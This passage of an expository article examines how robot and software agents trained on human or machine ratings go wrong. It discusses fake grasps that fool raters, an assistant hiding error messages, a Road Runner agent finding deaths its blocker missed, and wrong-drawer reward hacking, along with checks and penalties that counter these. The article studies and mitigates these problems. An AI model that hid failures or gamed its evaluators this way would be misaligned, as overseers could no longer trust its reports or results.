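Suppose an honest policy grasps the object in 60 per cent of its episodes and visibly fails in the rest. A trick policy never grasps anything but always looks as if it had. A real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, so the true returns are 0.6 and 0. The rater cannot tell real grasps from fake ones and values every apparent grasp at q, the probability they give to its being real. The observed returns are

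- honest policy: 0.6q
- trick policy: q

The trick scores higher than the other policy for every q above 0, because a more suspicious rater lowers both scores by the same factor. A trusting rater with q = 0.9 gives the trick 0.9 and the other policy 0.54, while a very suspicious rater with q = 0.1 gives them 0.1 and 0.06.

The rater could go further and rate an apparent grasp below an obvious failure. A policy that tries to grasp the object would then score higher than one that only appears to grasp it, but a robot that never reached for the object would score higher than both. Lang and colleagues prove the same point with a three-action example in which training never leads to the best action, however the rater answers the comparisons. The best action sometimes visibly fails, while a worse action always looks the same as the best action when it succeeds.

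A rater's suspicion can work when the honest policy can look different. In one of Lang and colleagues' software examples, an assistant has installed some graphics drivers and may try to install a second package. Stopping after the drivers scores 1 point, successfully installing the second package scores 11, and an openly reported failure scores −4. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and a failure hidden this way scores −5. The rater reads only the log, where a hidden failure looks the same as stopping early.

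If the installation works half the time, the best policy is to try it openly, with an average return of 3.5. A rater who believes an ambiguous log hides a failure half the time values that log at −2, compared with −4 for an open failure. Training therefore favours suppressing errors, which has an observed return of 4.5 but a true return of 3. Once the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six, they rate an ambiguous log below an open failure, and training returns to the open policy.

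The same level of suspicion that prevents deceptive inflation in the other setting causes overjustification when the installation works only one time in ten. The assistant should then stop early and get 1 point. But to a rater who is 90 per cent suspicious, stopping early looks like a hidden failure and has an observed return of −4.4. Training therefore favours an assistant that attempts the installation in full view, even though the true return is −2.5.

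### Checking some episodes fully

Random checks do change the result of the grasping example. Suppose someone fully checks a fraction d of the episodes, perhaps by making the robot lift its arm and seeing whether the object comes too, and rates those episodes by what really happened. The average ratings become

- honest policy: 0.6d + 0.6q(1 − d)
- trick policy: q(1 − d)

The honest policy wins when 0.6d is greater than 0.4q(1 − d), which rearranges to

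d / (1 − d) > 2q / 3

For q = 0.9 the right-hand side is 0.6, so d must be above 37.5 per cent. For q = 0.5 it must be above 25 per cent. Suspicion alone was useless, but it does reduce the amount of checking needed.

The requirement to check more than a third of all episodes depends heavily on how good the honest policy is. If it succeeds a fraction h of the time, the condition becomes d / (1 − d) > q(1 − h) / h. With q still at 0.9, a laboratory needs to check fewer than 5 per cent of episodes if the honest policy succeeds 95 per cent of the time, but 78 per cent if it succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Checks therefore matter most early in training, when real grasps are rare and faking one is the easier way to get a good rating. Spreading checks evenly over a training run would leave too few at the start and more than needed at the end.

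Penalising exposed fakes would also help. Subtracting 3 points for each one reduces the required share from 37.5 per cent to about 9. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this for language agents. In their set-up, a monitor reads the full record of the agent's actions and points out deception, and a verifier confirms or rejects the claim. Honest behaviour is the better strategy if the expected penalty is larger than what the agent gains from the evaluator's errors, and if the verifier is accurate enough that its mistakes never make a false claim more rewarding than a true one. On a robot, a heavy penalty may also punish honest attempts, because a real grasp that slips at the last moment may look like a fake.

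The robot must have no way of telling which episodes someone will check, or it could learn to grasp properly only in those. The results of the checks must also reach the policy. Real and fake grasps look the same in the rater's camera image, so a reward model that receives only that image must give them the same score, however many checked episodes it is trained on, and the robot will learn to fake grasps again. The reward model needs some input in which the two kinds of grasp differ, such as how far the gripper's fingers have closed.

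### If the rater knows the policy

So far q has been fixed, as the theorem requires, but a rater who keeps finding the gripper empty will stop trusting apparent grasps.

Lang and colleagues consider the extreme case of a rater who knows exactly which policy is running and how the world works, and who draws perfect conclusions from both. They prove that for such a rater, observed and true returns are equal on average. In the grasping example, this rater would value an apparent grasp at 1 from the honest policy and 0 from the trick policy. The policies would score 0.6 and 0 without any checks, and the rater would hardly need to watch. Lang and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic and do not build on it.

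The guarantee covers a policy's average rating, but reinforcement learning rewards individual episodes. Suppose the policy in training behaves honestly in half of its episodes and uses the trick in the other half. Apparent grasps then occur in 80 per cent of episodes (30 per cent real and 50 per cent fake), so a perfectly informed rater sets q at 0.375. The average rating is 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3, which equals the true return. But the trick episodes receive 0.375 each, while the honest ones receive 0.225 on average, so training shifts the policy towards the trick. As the trick becomes more frequent, q falls towards zero, but trick episodes are still rated higher on average than honest ones.

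An evaluator's knowledge of a policy's habits is therefore more useful for choosing between finished policies than for training one. But blind trials like *RoboArena*'s prevent evaluators from using that knowledge even when comparing finished policies.

### When the rater's view is known

The learner could also correct for the rater's limited view if it knew what the rater saw and believed. It could then look for a return function that explains the rater's choices given those beliefs. In the 2017 case, as Lang and Forré suggest, it would credit the rater's approval to the grasp the rater thought had happened, not to the hovering hand. It would then correctly learn that grasping is good.

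Lang and colleagues prove that this may still not be enough. Return to the neat napkin with an observed return of 9, and suppose the learner knows that the rater was 90 per cent sure it was intact. The choices then tell the learner that

0.9 × G(intact) + 0.1 × G(torn) = 9

This equation holds if an intact napkin is worth 10 and a torn one 0, if both are worth 9, or if an intact one is worth 8 and a torn one 18. A robot trained on the last pair would tear every napkin, and the ratings would contain no evidence that those values were wrong.

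By the general theorem of Lang and colleagues, two returns fit the same choices exactly when they differ by a constant plus a change that averages to zero under the rater's belief, whatever the rater observes. The change must also be one that a reward for individual situations could produce. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity. It is a worse problem than the potential shaping described by Skalse and colleagues, which moves reward around within an episode without affecting the best policy. The ambiguity can change the best policy, and more ratings of the same kind cannot settle which return is right.

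The requirement about individual situations offers one solution. If a torn napkin has the same value whether or not anyone can see the tear, a few episodes in which the tear faces the camera will determine that value for all the others. Lang and Forré give a similar example with computer code, in which an evaluator overlooks a security flaw in one program, so the feedback is compatible with a return that rewards security flaws. Adding a second program in which the evaluator does notice the flaw removes the ambiguity, although the evaluator is still wrong about the first. For a robot laboratory, this suggests including some episodes in which damage that is usually hidden is visible. This only helps with kinds of damage that somebody has thought of and that occur often enough to film.

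The learner must also know the rater's belief, which nobody can observe directly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the model of the belief causes only a small error in the return. They also construct an example with ambiguity in which a return that fits the feedback perfectly leads to worse behaviour than ignoring the problem. Li and colleagues object that someone has to specify the possible beliefs by hand for each task, which does not carry over to open-ended work. Lang and Forré try to reduce this burden by modelling beliefs about a few features, such as whether the hand holds the ball, instead of whole histories. They propose using large pretrained models to supply the features but have not run any experiments.

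### Small experiments, and few with robots

Lang and colleagues tested their correction on two software tasks. One is the driver installation described above. In the other, successfully installing a second package leaves no message in the log, so it looks the same as skipping the installation. The assistant can prove it succeeded by printing a long log, which the rater dislikes reading. The best policy is to install the package without printing the long log.

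| Task | Ordinary training | Training that models the rater's view |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers, success likely enough to try, rater 50% suspicious | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors |
| Drivers, success unlikely, rater 90% suspicious | Attempts it openly | Stops early (best) |
| Quiet installation, rater 90% trusting | Skips it | Installs quietly (best) |
| Quiet installation, rater 10% trusting | Prints a long log | Installs quietly (best) |

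Ordinary training missed the best policy in all four cases, and training that modelled what the rater could see found it in three. Theory predicts the two successes with the quiet installation, where the ratings contain enough information to determine the return. In the two driver cases, the ratings leave some ambiguity about the return, and Lang and colleagues attribute the one success there to luck.

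These results confirm little more than that the mathematics works as described. The tests had advantages that a real project would not have: each task had only a few possible steps, the raters were formulas, and the learner was given the raters' exact beliefs, along with their exact choice probabilities instead of a finite sample of answers.

Work since then has come closer to robots without quite reaching the question. *MONA* (2025) includes a simulated grid on which an agent earns a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a block go in. By first pushing another block in front of the camera, the agent can keep collecting points. This is a neat relative of the 2017 hand, but no person rates anything, and the agent's world is a board with two blocks. In *CriticHack* (2026), researchers trained simulated robot arms against a machine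 evaluator, but the failures it examines, such as moving the wrong drawer, happen in full view. (Machine evaluators can also fail to report that a view is missing, which adds a problem that human raters may not have.)

Nobody appears to have published a direct test that trains a physical robot on people's ratings while varying how much the raters can see. Such a test would need an independent record of what happened in every episode, for instance from sensors inside the objects. A laboratory with that record would normally use it as the reward instead of asking raters, which may be why the best-known example is still an animation from 2017.

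## Rare and dangerous behaviour

Even a rater with a perfect view can judge only the episodes that take place. A kitchen robot may very occasionally drop a knife in plain view, and any rater who saw this would fail the attempt. But if no rated episode contains a drop, neither another camera nor random checks of those episodes would help, because each one really is as good as it looks.

### How many episodes it takes

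If a harm has probability p in each episode, the chance of seeing it at least once in n episodes is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a robot drops a knife once in 1,000 episodes on average. RECAP's robots collected 300 rated episodes in each round of folding T-shirts and shorts. A batch of that size would have only a 26 per cent chance of including a drop. Raising the chance to 95 per cent would take about 3,000 episodes.

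A run of n episodes without a drop does not rule out a drop rate p as high as roughly 3/n, the value at which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05. If the true rate were higher than that, such a run would happen less than one time in twenty.

| Episodes without a drop | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 harm would have appeared | Highest rate the record leaves plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5% | 1 in 9 |
| 300 | 26% | 1 in 100 |
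| 600 | 45% | 1 in 200 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 1 in 1,000 |

The first row is close to common practice. According to *How do you know if you're making progress?*, a post by the developers of the robot benchmark PhAIL, many papers on vision-language-action models base their success rates on 10 to 25 attempts per task. Even the rate in the last row is not very reassuring for a commercial product, because a thousand robots doing ten tasks a day each would drop ten knives a day.

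The 3/n rule also assumes that the policy stays the same and that the test episodes resemble those in actual use. Each round of training changes the policy, so the clean episodes from earlier rounds came from a different policy than the current one. Tests in tidy laboratory kitchens violate the second assumption because the kitchens where the robot will be used are messier.

Measuring how often a policy fails takes far more episodes than seeing it fail once. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a policy for the four-legged Go2 robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 attempts. At that rate, seeing one failure takes about 2,800 attempts on average. Estimating the rate to within about 10 per cent takes 100 failures, or about 280,000 attempts.

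Success labels also become less informative as the robot improves. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If the robot succeeds a fraction s of the time, the average label carries

−s log₂(s) − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s) bits

The average information per episode is 1 bit at 50 per cent success, 0.14 at 98 per cent and 0.01 at 99.9 per cent. At 98 per cent, each success carries about 0.03 bits and each failure about 5.6, so a rater may watch fifty episodes to see one informative failure. Paxton (2026), in a note on robot evaluation, quotes Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna as saying that "evaluation is the bottleneck", because a good signal takes so long to obtain once models do fairly well.

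Laboratories make dangerous episodes rarer still. Tian and colleagues point out that staff avoid collecting hazardous behaviour because it costs time and can break the robot, and that when failures do happen, people often filter them out of public datasets, which exist mainly to supply good demonstrations for imitation. (The same gap affects the training of machine evaluators.)

### Why a choice hides the size of a harm

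Even if the ratings include the rare harm, comparisons can lead to the wrong policy because they record which episode was better but not by how much.

Suppose a robot clears the table by stacking knives loosely on the plates. This saves time worth 1 point in every episode, but once in 1,000 episodes a knife slides off and injures someone, which loses 5,000 points. On average the robot gains 1 point and loses 5 per episode, for a return of −4. A second robot carries the knives separately and always scores 0, so it is better. But raters who compare one episode from each robot will choose the stacking robot 99.9 per cent of the time, even if they judge every comparison correctly.

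The damage this does depends on what the reward model receives. A model that receives video of the whole episode can at least distinguish episodes with injuries from those without. Its training data of 10,000 comparisons would include about ten injuries, all rejected by the raters. For the careful robot to score higher on average, the model would have to assign an injury a value of about −1,000 or lower. But under the choice formula, a gap of 10 already means that raters would prefer the injury only once in 22,000 comparisons, so ten rejections fit a gap of 10 almost as well as a gap of 5,000. If the model assigns −10, the stacking robot's average return is +0.99 and training favours it. The value the model learns will depend on details such as when its training stops, and hardly at all on how severe the injuries were.

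A reward model does worse when it receives only the strategy, as when it scores a planned movement before the robot carries it out, or a clip that ends with the knife still on the plate. Clean episodes and injuries then look the same, so the model has to give them the same value. To fit a preference of 99.9 per cent, it must rate stacking 6.9 points above carrying the knives separately, although stacking is 4 points worse. Raters who make mistakes at the rate in the formula would choose stacking 73 per cent of the time, which gives it an advantage of 1.0. The injuries lower that advantage by less than 0.01.

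An average of numerical scores gives rare, dangerous behaviour enough weight only if the scale goes low enough. *RoboArena*'s lowest score is 0, for a robot that makes no progress on its task, so an evaluator can't give a lower score to one that hurts somebody. If the stacking robot normally scores 90, one zero in 1,000 episodes lowers its average to 89.9, which is still higher than that of a careful robot that always scores 85. This matters little for *RoboArena*'s purpose of ranking policies on ordinary tasks. RECAP has a related limit because its large fixed penalty for failure is the same for a crumpled shirt as for a scorched one.

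An engineer can set the penalty for an injury by hand and ask raters only to identify injuries. Alternatively, raters can judge the agent's decision, and mark it down for stacking knives loosely even when none fall. Both options require somebody to recognise the danger, and the first also requires the injury to appear in the data.

### Blocking dangerous actions

The most direct way to stop a learning robot from causing harm is to have a person watch it and step in. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Trial without Error* on three Atari games. They defined certain events as catastrophes, such as the agent's paddle coming near the bottom of the screen in Pong. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game, stopped each catastrophic action just before it took effect and substituted a safe one. The agent received a penalty for each attempt. A second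 network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the agent could die in more ways, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but deaths didn't stop.

Penalties alone did not prevent catastrophes in Pong. Saunders and colleagues compared an agent whose catastrophic actions were blocked with one that was free to take them but received a huge penalty each time. The second agent's catastrophe rate fell to a low level and stayed there, probably because of forgetting. Once an agent avoids a catastrophe, it no longer receives the penalty, and further training gradually overwrites what it learned. Even the blocked agent, after mastering the game, kept attempting about one catastrophe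 per hundred episodes. That rate dropped to 0.3 per hundred when the researchers switched learning off, and to zero when they also removed the randomness from its choices. A penalty of the right size may therefore still fail if the agent receives it too rarely.

In Road Runner, the agent could collect more points by dying at the right moment and replaying an easy level, so it was rewarded for finding deaths that the Blocker missed. After 16 million frames, an agent overseen by an early version of the Blocker found a way to die by running along the top of the screen and waiting in the corner to be caught. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained Blocker cut deaths by a factor of 20.

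The larger obstacle was the cost of labour, which Saunders and colleagues calculated as

time = seconds per judgement × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took a little over four hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation, because the untrained agent attempted one every 166 observations. Once trained, it attempted one in about 100,000, and collecting the same number of examples would have taken 110 days. Current robots start from demonstrations and are usually past the clumsy stage before anyone supervises them, so they resemble the trained agent. The method also works only if the person can see the danger coming and avert it at the last moment, in a setting slow enough for human reactions.

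*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a more recent safeguard, which raises an alarm when the camera images are unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are highly uncertain. It does not have to recognise particular catastrophes, and it predicted 91 per cent of failures. Requiring both signs reduces false alarms, but the paper suggests accepting either one where a failure could endanger people. Both signs might be absent when a robot confidently does something dangerous in a familiar setting, such as stacking knives in a kitchen.

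### Rating behaviour that never happened

Saunders and colleagues suggested reducing the labour by looking for catastrophes early, possibly in simulation. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues did this in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), using a learned model of the environment. Their method, ReQueST, generates imaginary episodes and asks a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. It looks for behaviour that the reward model is unsure about, behaviour that the model rates very high or very low, and behaviour unlike anything already labelled. Episodes that the model rates very high can reveal errors in the reward before any agent has exploited them.

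In the clearest test, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square while avoiding a trap near the opposite corner. During training it started beside the goal and had no reason to go near the trap, but in the final test it started beside the trap. ReQueST learned to label every unsafe position correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. Reward models trained only on episodes the agent had actually carried out learned none of the unsafe positions, and their agents ended up in the trap 75 per cent of the time.

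The raters in this experiment were programs that had been given the trap's location. An engineer set the values of good, neutral and unsafe steps by hand. This avoids having to infer the size of a harm from comparisons, but a single "unsafe" label covers both a scratched table and a cut hand.

Researchers using ReQueST also have to balance realism against usefulness. In the trap test, it found the danger only when Reddy and colleagues allowed it to generate positions that the agent could not have reached from its starting point. In a car-racing game, it worked best when every generated sequence was physically possible. Human raters can have trouble judging an impossible scene, and their answers may be a poor guide to real scenes.

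Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea with real people and camera images in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The agent collected apples in a simulated arena with a cliff at its edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, and their recordings trained a network to predict what the agent would see after each action. One contractor then spent ten hours watching clips generated by this network and drawing a curve of the reward at each moment, from −1 to 1. The first 500 clips showed random behaviour, and the other 200 showed behaviour that the reward model rated highest or lowest.

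The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average. A conventional learner, given the true reward, collected all three but fell off the cliff more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, and all of them were contractors' mistakes while exploring. Removing those falls from the data and repeating the process made little difference to the final agent's safety.

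So the model had recordings of the edge and did not need recordings of falls. The contractor had instructions to draw a negative reward near the edge, which means somebody had already identified the danger and the contractor could see the robot approaching it. Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks have no such visible approach. For example, a porcelain cup held above a stone floor is safe until the robot opens its grip, and then the cup is lost. Rahtz and colleagues also leave open whether the method would work for a real robot task such as loading a dishwasher.

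### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Engineers who have a simulator can search it for conditions that make a policy fail. *ROBOGATE* (2026) varies eight conditions for a robot that picks objects up and puts them down, including the object's weight, its friction and the number of obstacles. It concentrates its tests near the boundary between success and failure. It treats running out of time as degraded performance but has a zero-tolerance rule for collisions. This rule is crude but practical, because it stops thousands of good episodes from outweighing one dangerous one. However, the search covers only those eight conditions, so it would not reveal that a robot becomes unsafe when a child reaches across the table.

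*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two search methods found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system, while plain random testing found none. One method, adaptive stress testing, can uncover failures by disturbing what the vehicle perceives. The other trains a generator to produce failures. It needs more computing, but the failures it found were more varied and more likely to occur.

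A failure found this way shows that the robot can go wrong, but not how often it will. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) distinguishes between these two goals and notes that methods built to find individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the ways a system can fail. To estimate the rate, researchers often use importance sampling, which makes failures common in the test and then corrects for having done so:

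estimated rate = (1/N) × sum, over the failures, of (the scenario's real probability / its probability in the test)

Suppose a kitchen robot drops knives only when the handle is wet. Wet handles occur in 1 episode in 200, and the robot then drops one knife in five, so the overall rate is 1 in 1,000. A laboratory that wets the handle in half its episodes will see about 30 drops in 300 episodes. Wet handles are 100 times as common in the test as in real kitchens, so the laboratory counts each drop as one hundredth of a drop, and the estimate is 30 × 0.01 / 300 = 0.001. Testing with wet handles at their normal frequency would need about 33,000 episodes for an equally precise estimate.

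The calculation depends on knowing how often handles are wet in real kitchens. It is also unreliable if the laboratory has misjudged the cause of the drops. Dry handles are about half as common in the test as in reality, so a single drop with a dry handle would count as two and increase the estimate by more than six times its original value. If the laboratory had tested only wet handles, it would have missed that drop. The Go2 researchers guard against this by mixing some ordinary scenarios into the test, so that every scenario can still appear.

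Some failures come from the policy itself, because many robot policies choose their actions partly at random. The same robot in the same kitchen may behave differently on its thousandth attempt. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a rare event occurs by altering a copy of the agent's network to make the event more frequent, then correcting for the change. They tested the method on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, with more than 300 events as rare as one in a billion.

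An estimated rate would also help with the comparison problem. A person who would choose the stacking robot from any ordinary pair of videos could reject it after reading that it injures someone once in 1,000 meals.

### Stress tests inside a video model

In a conventional simulator, someone has to build every knife, plate and bag. A world model is a network that instead learns from recordings to predict what the robot's cameras will show next, given the robot's actions. The policy responds to the predicted images with new actions, and this can continue for a whole imaginary episode. Rahtz and colleagues used a smaller version of this approach for their apple arena.

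In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind adapted Google's video generator Veo to simulate a two-armed robot. To look for unsafe behaviour, the team generated scenes containing a hazard, such as a knife or a hot object, and paired each with an instruction that could be interpreted dangerously, such as "Pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles is unsafe to handle. A language model discarded scenes where the safe action was clear from the image alone or the instruction alone. The team then ran the policies in the remaining scenes and reproduced some of the unsafe behaviour on a real robot.

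That reproduction is good evidence that the method can find real problems. The team also ran more than 1,600 real trials and found that Veo ranked eight versions of a policy accurately on ordinary tasks. When the researchers changed the background, added distracting objects or replaced the object to be moved, predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.86 for the strongest policy, although the predicted rates were too low. The videos also showed why a robot failed. One policy, told to put a pink brush in a bowl, reached for a more familiar banana. But each episode lasted eight seconds, and scenes designed to contain hazards cannot show how often a robot would cause harm in an ordinary kitchen.

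A video model can also fail to show a danger that it is capable of generating. If a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans from high above a table, the beans may or may not spill, and a single generated video shows only one outcome. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) steers the model towards the bad outcome. Video models of this kind turn random noise into video, and the starting noise determines which possible outcome appears. StressDream asks a vision-language model whether the video shows, for instance, spilled beans, and adjusts the noise to move the answer towards yes. It also keeps the noise statistically ordinary, because unusual noise produces implausible videos.

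For 100 real attempts that had failed, unsteered videos showed a failure 54 per cent of the time and steered ones 94 per cent. A model that always predicted failure would have scored 100 per cent on this test, so Seo and colleagues also checked for false alarms, using a simple simulated car for which they could calculate which failures were possible. Steering rarely produced impossible failures as long as the noise stayed ordinary. Even when steered, the robot model did not show beans spilling from a closed bag.

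The researchers then used these tests to improve a policy. They started with 40 successful demonstrations per task and gave a tenth of the normal weight to any that failed under steering. Success on the real robot rose from 39 per cent with equal weights to 71 per cent, over 20 attempts per task. Ordinary success labels reward a lucky drop from a height as much as a careful placement, and the new weights correct this. They don't account for probability, because the method looks for a plausible worst case. A spill that happens one time in three and one that happens one time in 300 can therefore lead to the same low weight. Someone also has to describe the failure in words before the method can look for it.

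### Dangers the generator cannot show

Seo and colleagues tried to steer a driving model towards collisions before and after training it on collision videos. Before that training, the model could not produce a convincing collision even when steered towards one. Raters would therefore have had no convincing crashes to rate poorly, however many of the model's videos they watched.

Having failures in the training data is not enough either. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the same policies in seven world models and a conventional reference simulator. They looked for small changes to a scene that sharply reduced a policy's success. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate in the simulator from 100 per cent to zero. Four of the world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage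 points.

Across 60 such changes, the world models understated the effect in 95.2 per cent of cases. This is partly expected, because Zhang and colleagues picked changes with large effects, which a model that made random errors would understate more often than overstate. But the errors were also large, typically around 50 percentage points, while repeat runs in the reference simulator differed by no more than 2 points on average. A laboratory that relied on these models would wrongly conclude that its robot can handle a turned bottle.

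The models' predictions were also inaccurate about the kind of failure. Zhang and colleagues sorted failures into bad plans, such as choosing the wrong object, and bad execution, such as dropping the right one. The predicted rates were wrong by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, compared with a difference of 6 points between repeat runs of the simulator. In one block-sorting task, a policy failed at grasping the small block in 66 per cent of episodes and at placing a block in 16 per cent. One world model predicted 6 and 46 per cent, so raters judging its videos would have spent most of their effort on placing errors, although grasping was the more common problem.

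These failures were common, so there were plenty of examples to learn from. Nobody has a comparable test for harms that occur once in 1,000 episodes, and there is little reason to expect the models to do better on those. Recording more accidents would provide more examples, but deliberately causing them is acceptable only when the harm is minor, such as spilled beans, and not when people could be injured. Rahtz and colleagues suggest filming harmless substitutes, such as falling plastic cups, in the hope that the model will generalise to porcelain. But plastic cups bounce, so the model would have to learn from other data that porcelain breaks. Video generators trained on the internet may already have learned this. However, Google filters unsafe content out of Veo's training videos, and the Gemini Robotics Team does not report how much footage of accidents remains.

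## What happens to a learned reward as the robot improves

Some behaviour, such as dropping a knife, is hard to rate because it seldom happens under the current policy. But training changes the policy, and behaviour that was rare or absent when people gave their ratings can become common. The reward model then has to score episodes unlike those it was trained on, and its mistakes affect the next round of training. If this goes far enough, the predicted reward keeps rising while real performance falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

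The argument for expecting it has three premises:

1. Ratings cover only what earlier policies did.
2. A better policy does things that earlier policies did not.
3. Training favours whatever the reward model overvalues among those things.

The first premise is true almost by definition (ratings of imagined episodes, as in ReQueST, are an exception). The other two depend on the task, the reward model and how hard the policy is trained. The most detailed experiment on robots suggests that the argument can hold without the second premise. In that experiment, a fault that the robot already showed in one attempt in seven before training caused serious trouble.

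### Early evidence from games and simulations

Christiano and colleagues saw bizarre behaviour in 2017 when they fitted reward models only to early ratings. These models captured only part of the true reward because the agent later spent its time in different situations. In the video game Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

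Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, took reward models from successful training runs on nine games, froze them and trained new agents on them from scratch. This gave no significant improvement in any game, although a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. They found loopholes that sharply raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed.

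The agent's capability also matters. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty rewards by hand for simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game, then trained policy networks of different sizes on them. With five of the nine, larger networks earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. One of these rewards used the average speed of all cars near a motorway junction as a stand-in for short journeys. Small networks taught an automated car to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because the far more numerous cars on the motorway no longer had to make room, but the people in the stopped car never reached their destination.

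In four of the five cases, the change came abruptly at a certain network size, so an engineer extrapolating from smaller networks would have had no warning. Greater capability did not always hurt. In the Atari game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points along the way. These rewards were hand-written, so the results are evidence of how stronger training affects an existing fault in the reward, not of how ratings produce one.

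McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) come closer to that question in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They learned a reward for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, from artificial choices generated by applying the standard formula to the true reward. The artificial raters made only the random mistakes that the formula allows for, so any serious fault probably came from the sample of episodes or the reward model. The researchers varied how long the original agent practised but kept the number of comparisons the same. With more practice, the original agent did better, but new agents trained on the finished reward did worse.

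The comparisons partly explain why. After 8 million steps of practice, nearly all the clips showed good running, whereas after 1 million they ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model for the better runner was trained on too little poor running to guide an untrained policy. A company could run into the same problem if it improves its robot, keeps the reward model and later uses that model to train a new policy network, even though the old robot works well.

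In a simpler task with two rooms, the agent earned reward by staying in the inner room, so the comparisons contained little from the outer one. Some reward models wrongly gave places in the outer room a high reward, and many new agents went there and earned almost nothing. Averaging five reward models removed the problem because they made different mistakes, but averaging can't remove a mistake that all five share. Longer practice, which did so much damage in HalfCheetah, made no clear difference here.

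### Why a low average error is not enough

*CriticHack* cites 2025 work by Fluri, Lang and colleagues showing that a reward model can predict ratings with low error and still lead to a policy that falls well short of the best one. Checking that the error is small before using the model is therefore not a sufficient safeguard.

Suppose people rate 1,000 attempts at folding a napkin. In 999 of them, the robot folds it normally, which is worth 8 points, and the reward model predicts 8. In the other, the robot rolls the napkin into a tube, which is worth nothing, but the model predicts 10. The average error is only 0.01 points per attempt. Training nevertheless favours a robot that rolls every napkin, and each roll is worth 8 points less to the owner than a normal fold.

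The average error rose from 0.01 to 10 because rolling became 1,000 times as common. In general, if training makes no kind of episode more than k times as common as it was among the rated episodes, the average error can grow by up to a factor of k. Keeping the policy close to its starting point limits k. It also limits improvement, because a good behaviour that starts out rare has to become much more common.

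### The wrong drawer

*CriticHack* tested these ideas on a robot arm with Robometer, a machine evaluator trained on video of many robot tasks. Robometer takes eight frames of an attempt and the written instruction, and estimates the probability that the robot succeeded. The researchers froze Robometer and used its estimate as the reward.

The simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. If an attempt failed and the robot had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt counted as a wrong-object failure, meaning the robot had performed the requested action on an object other than the one named. The simulator recorded every drawer's position, so the researchers knew what had happened without relying on Robometer or a rater.

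Five copies of a policy learned from Robometer's estimates and five from the true outcome, measured by how far the middle drawer had opened. Each made 5,040 practice attempts. Three copies of each kind then ran on a physical arm, without further training, for 120 trials per reward.

| Reward used in training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong object | Real robot: success | Real robot: wrong object |
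|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True outcome | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In simulation, training with Robometer as the reward raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training with the true outcome as the reward raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6, though the 1.6-point rise is within the margin of error. The policy, task and training method were the same, so the reward caused the difference. Three more training runs per reward gave a similar result. So did RoboReward-8B, another machine evaluator, which raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6.

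On the physical robot, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than those trained on the true outcome. The uncertainty is wide, from about 4 to 25 points, but each of the three Robometer policies did worse than all three of the others. All six policies still failed most attempts, so the results describe an early stage of learning.

### How the fault stayed hidden

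Robometer separated successes from failures, and the robot's success rate rose during training. Engineers commonly check for both before trusting a reward model.

The usual measure of separation is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect evaluator. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer reached 0.850. But when the failures were all wrong-object failures, the figure was only 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure looked good because 352 of the 424 failures were of other kinds, mostly attempts that achieved very little, and against those Robometer scored 0.914. The overall figure is just the weighted average:

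0.83 × 0.914 + 0.17 × 0.539 = 0.850

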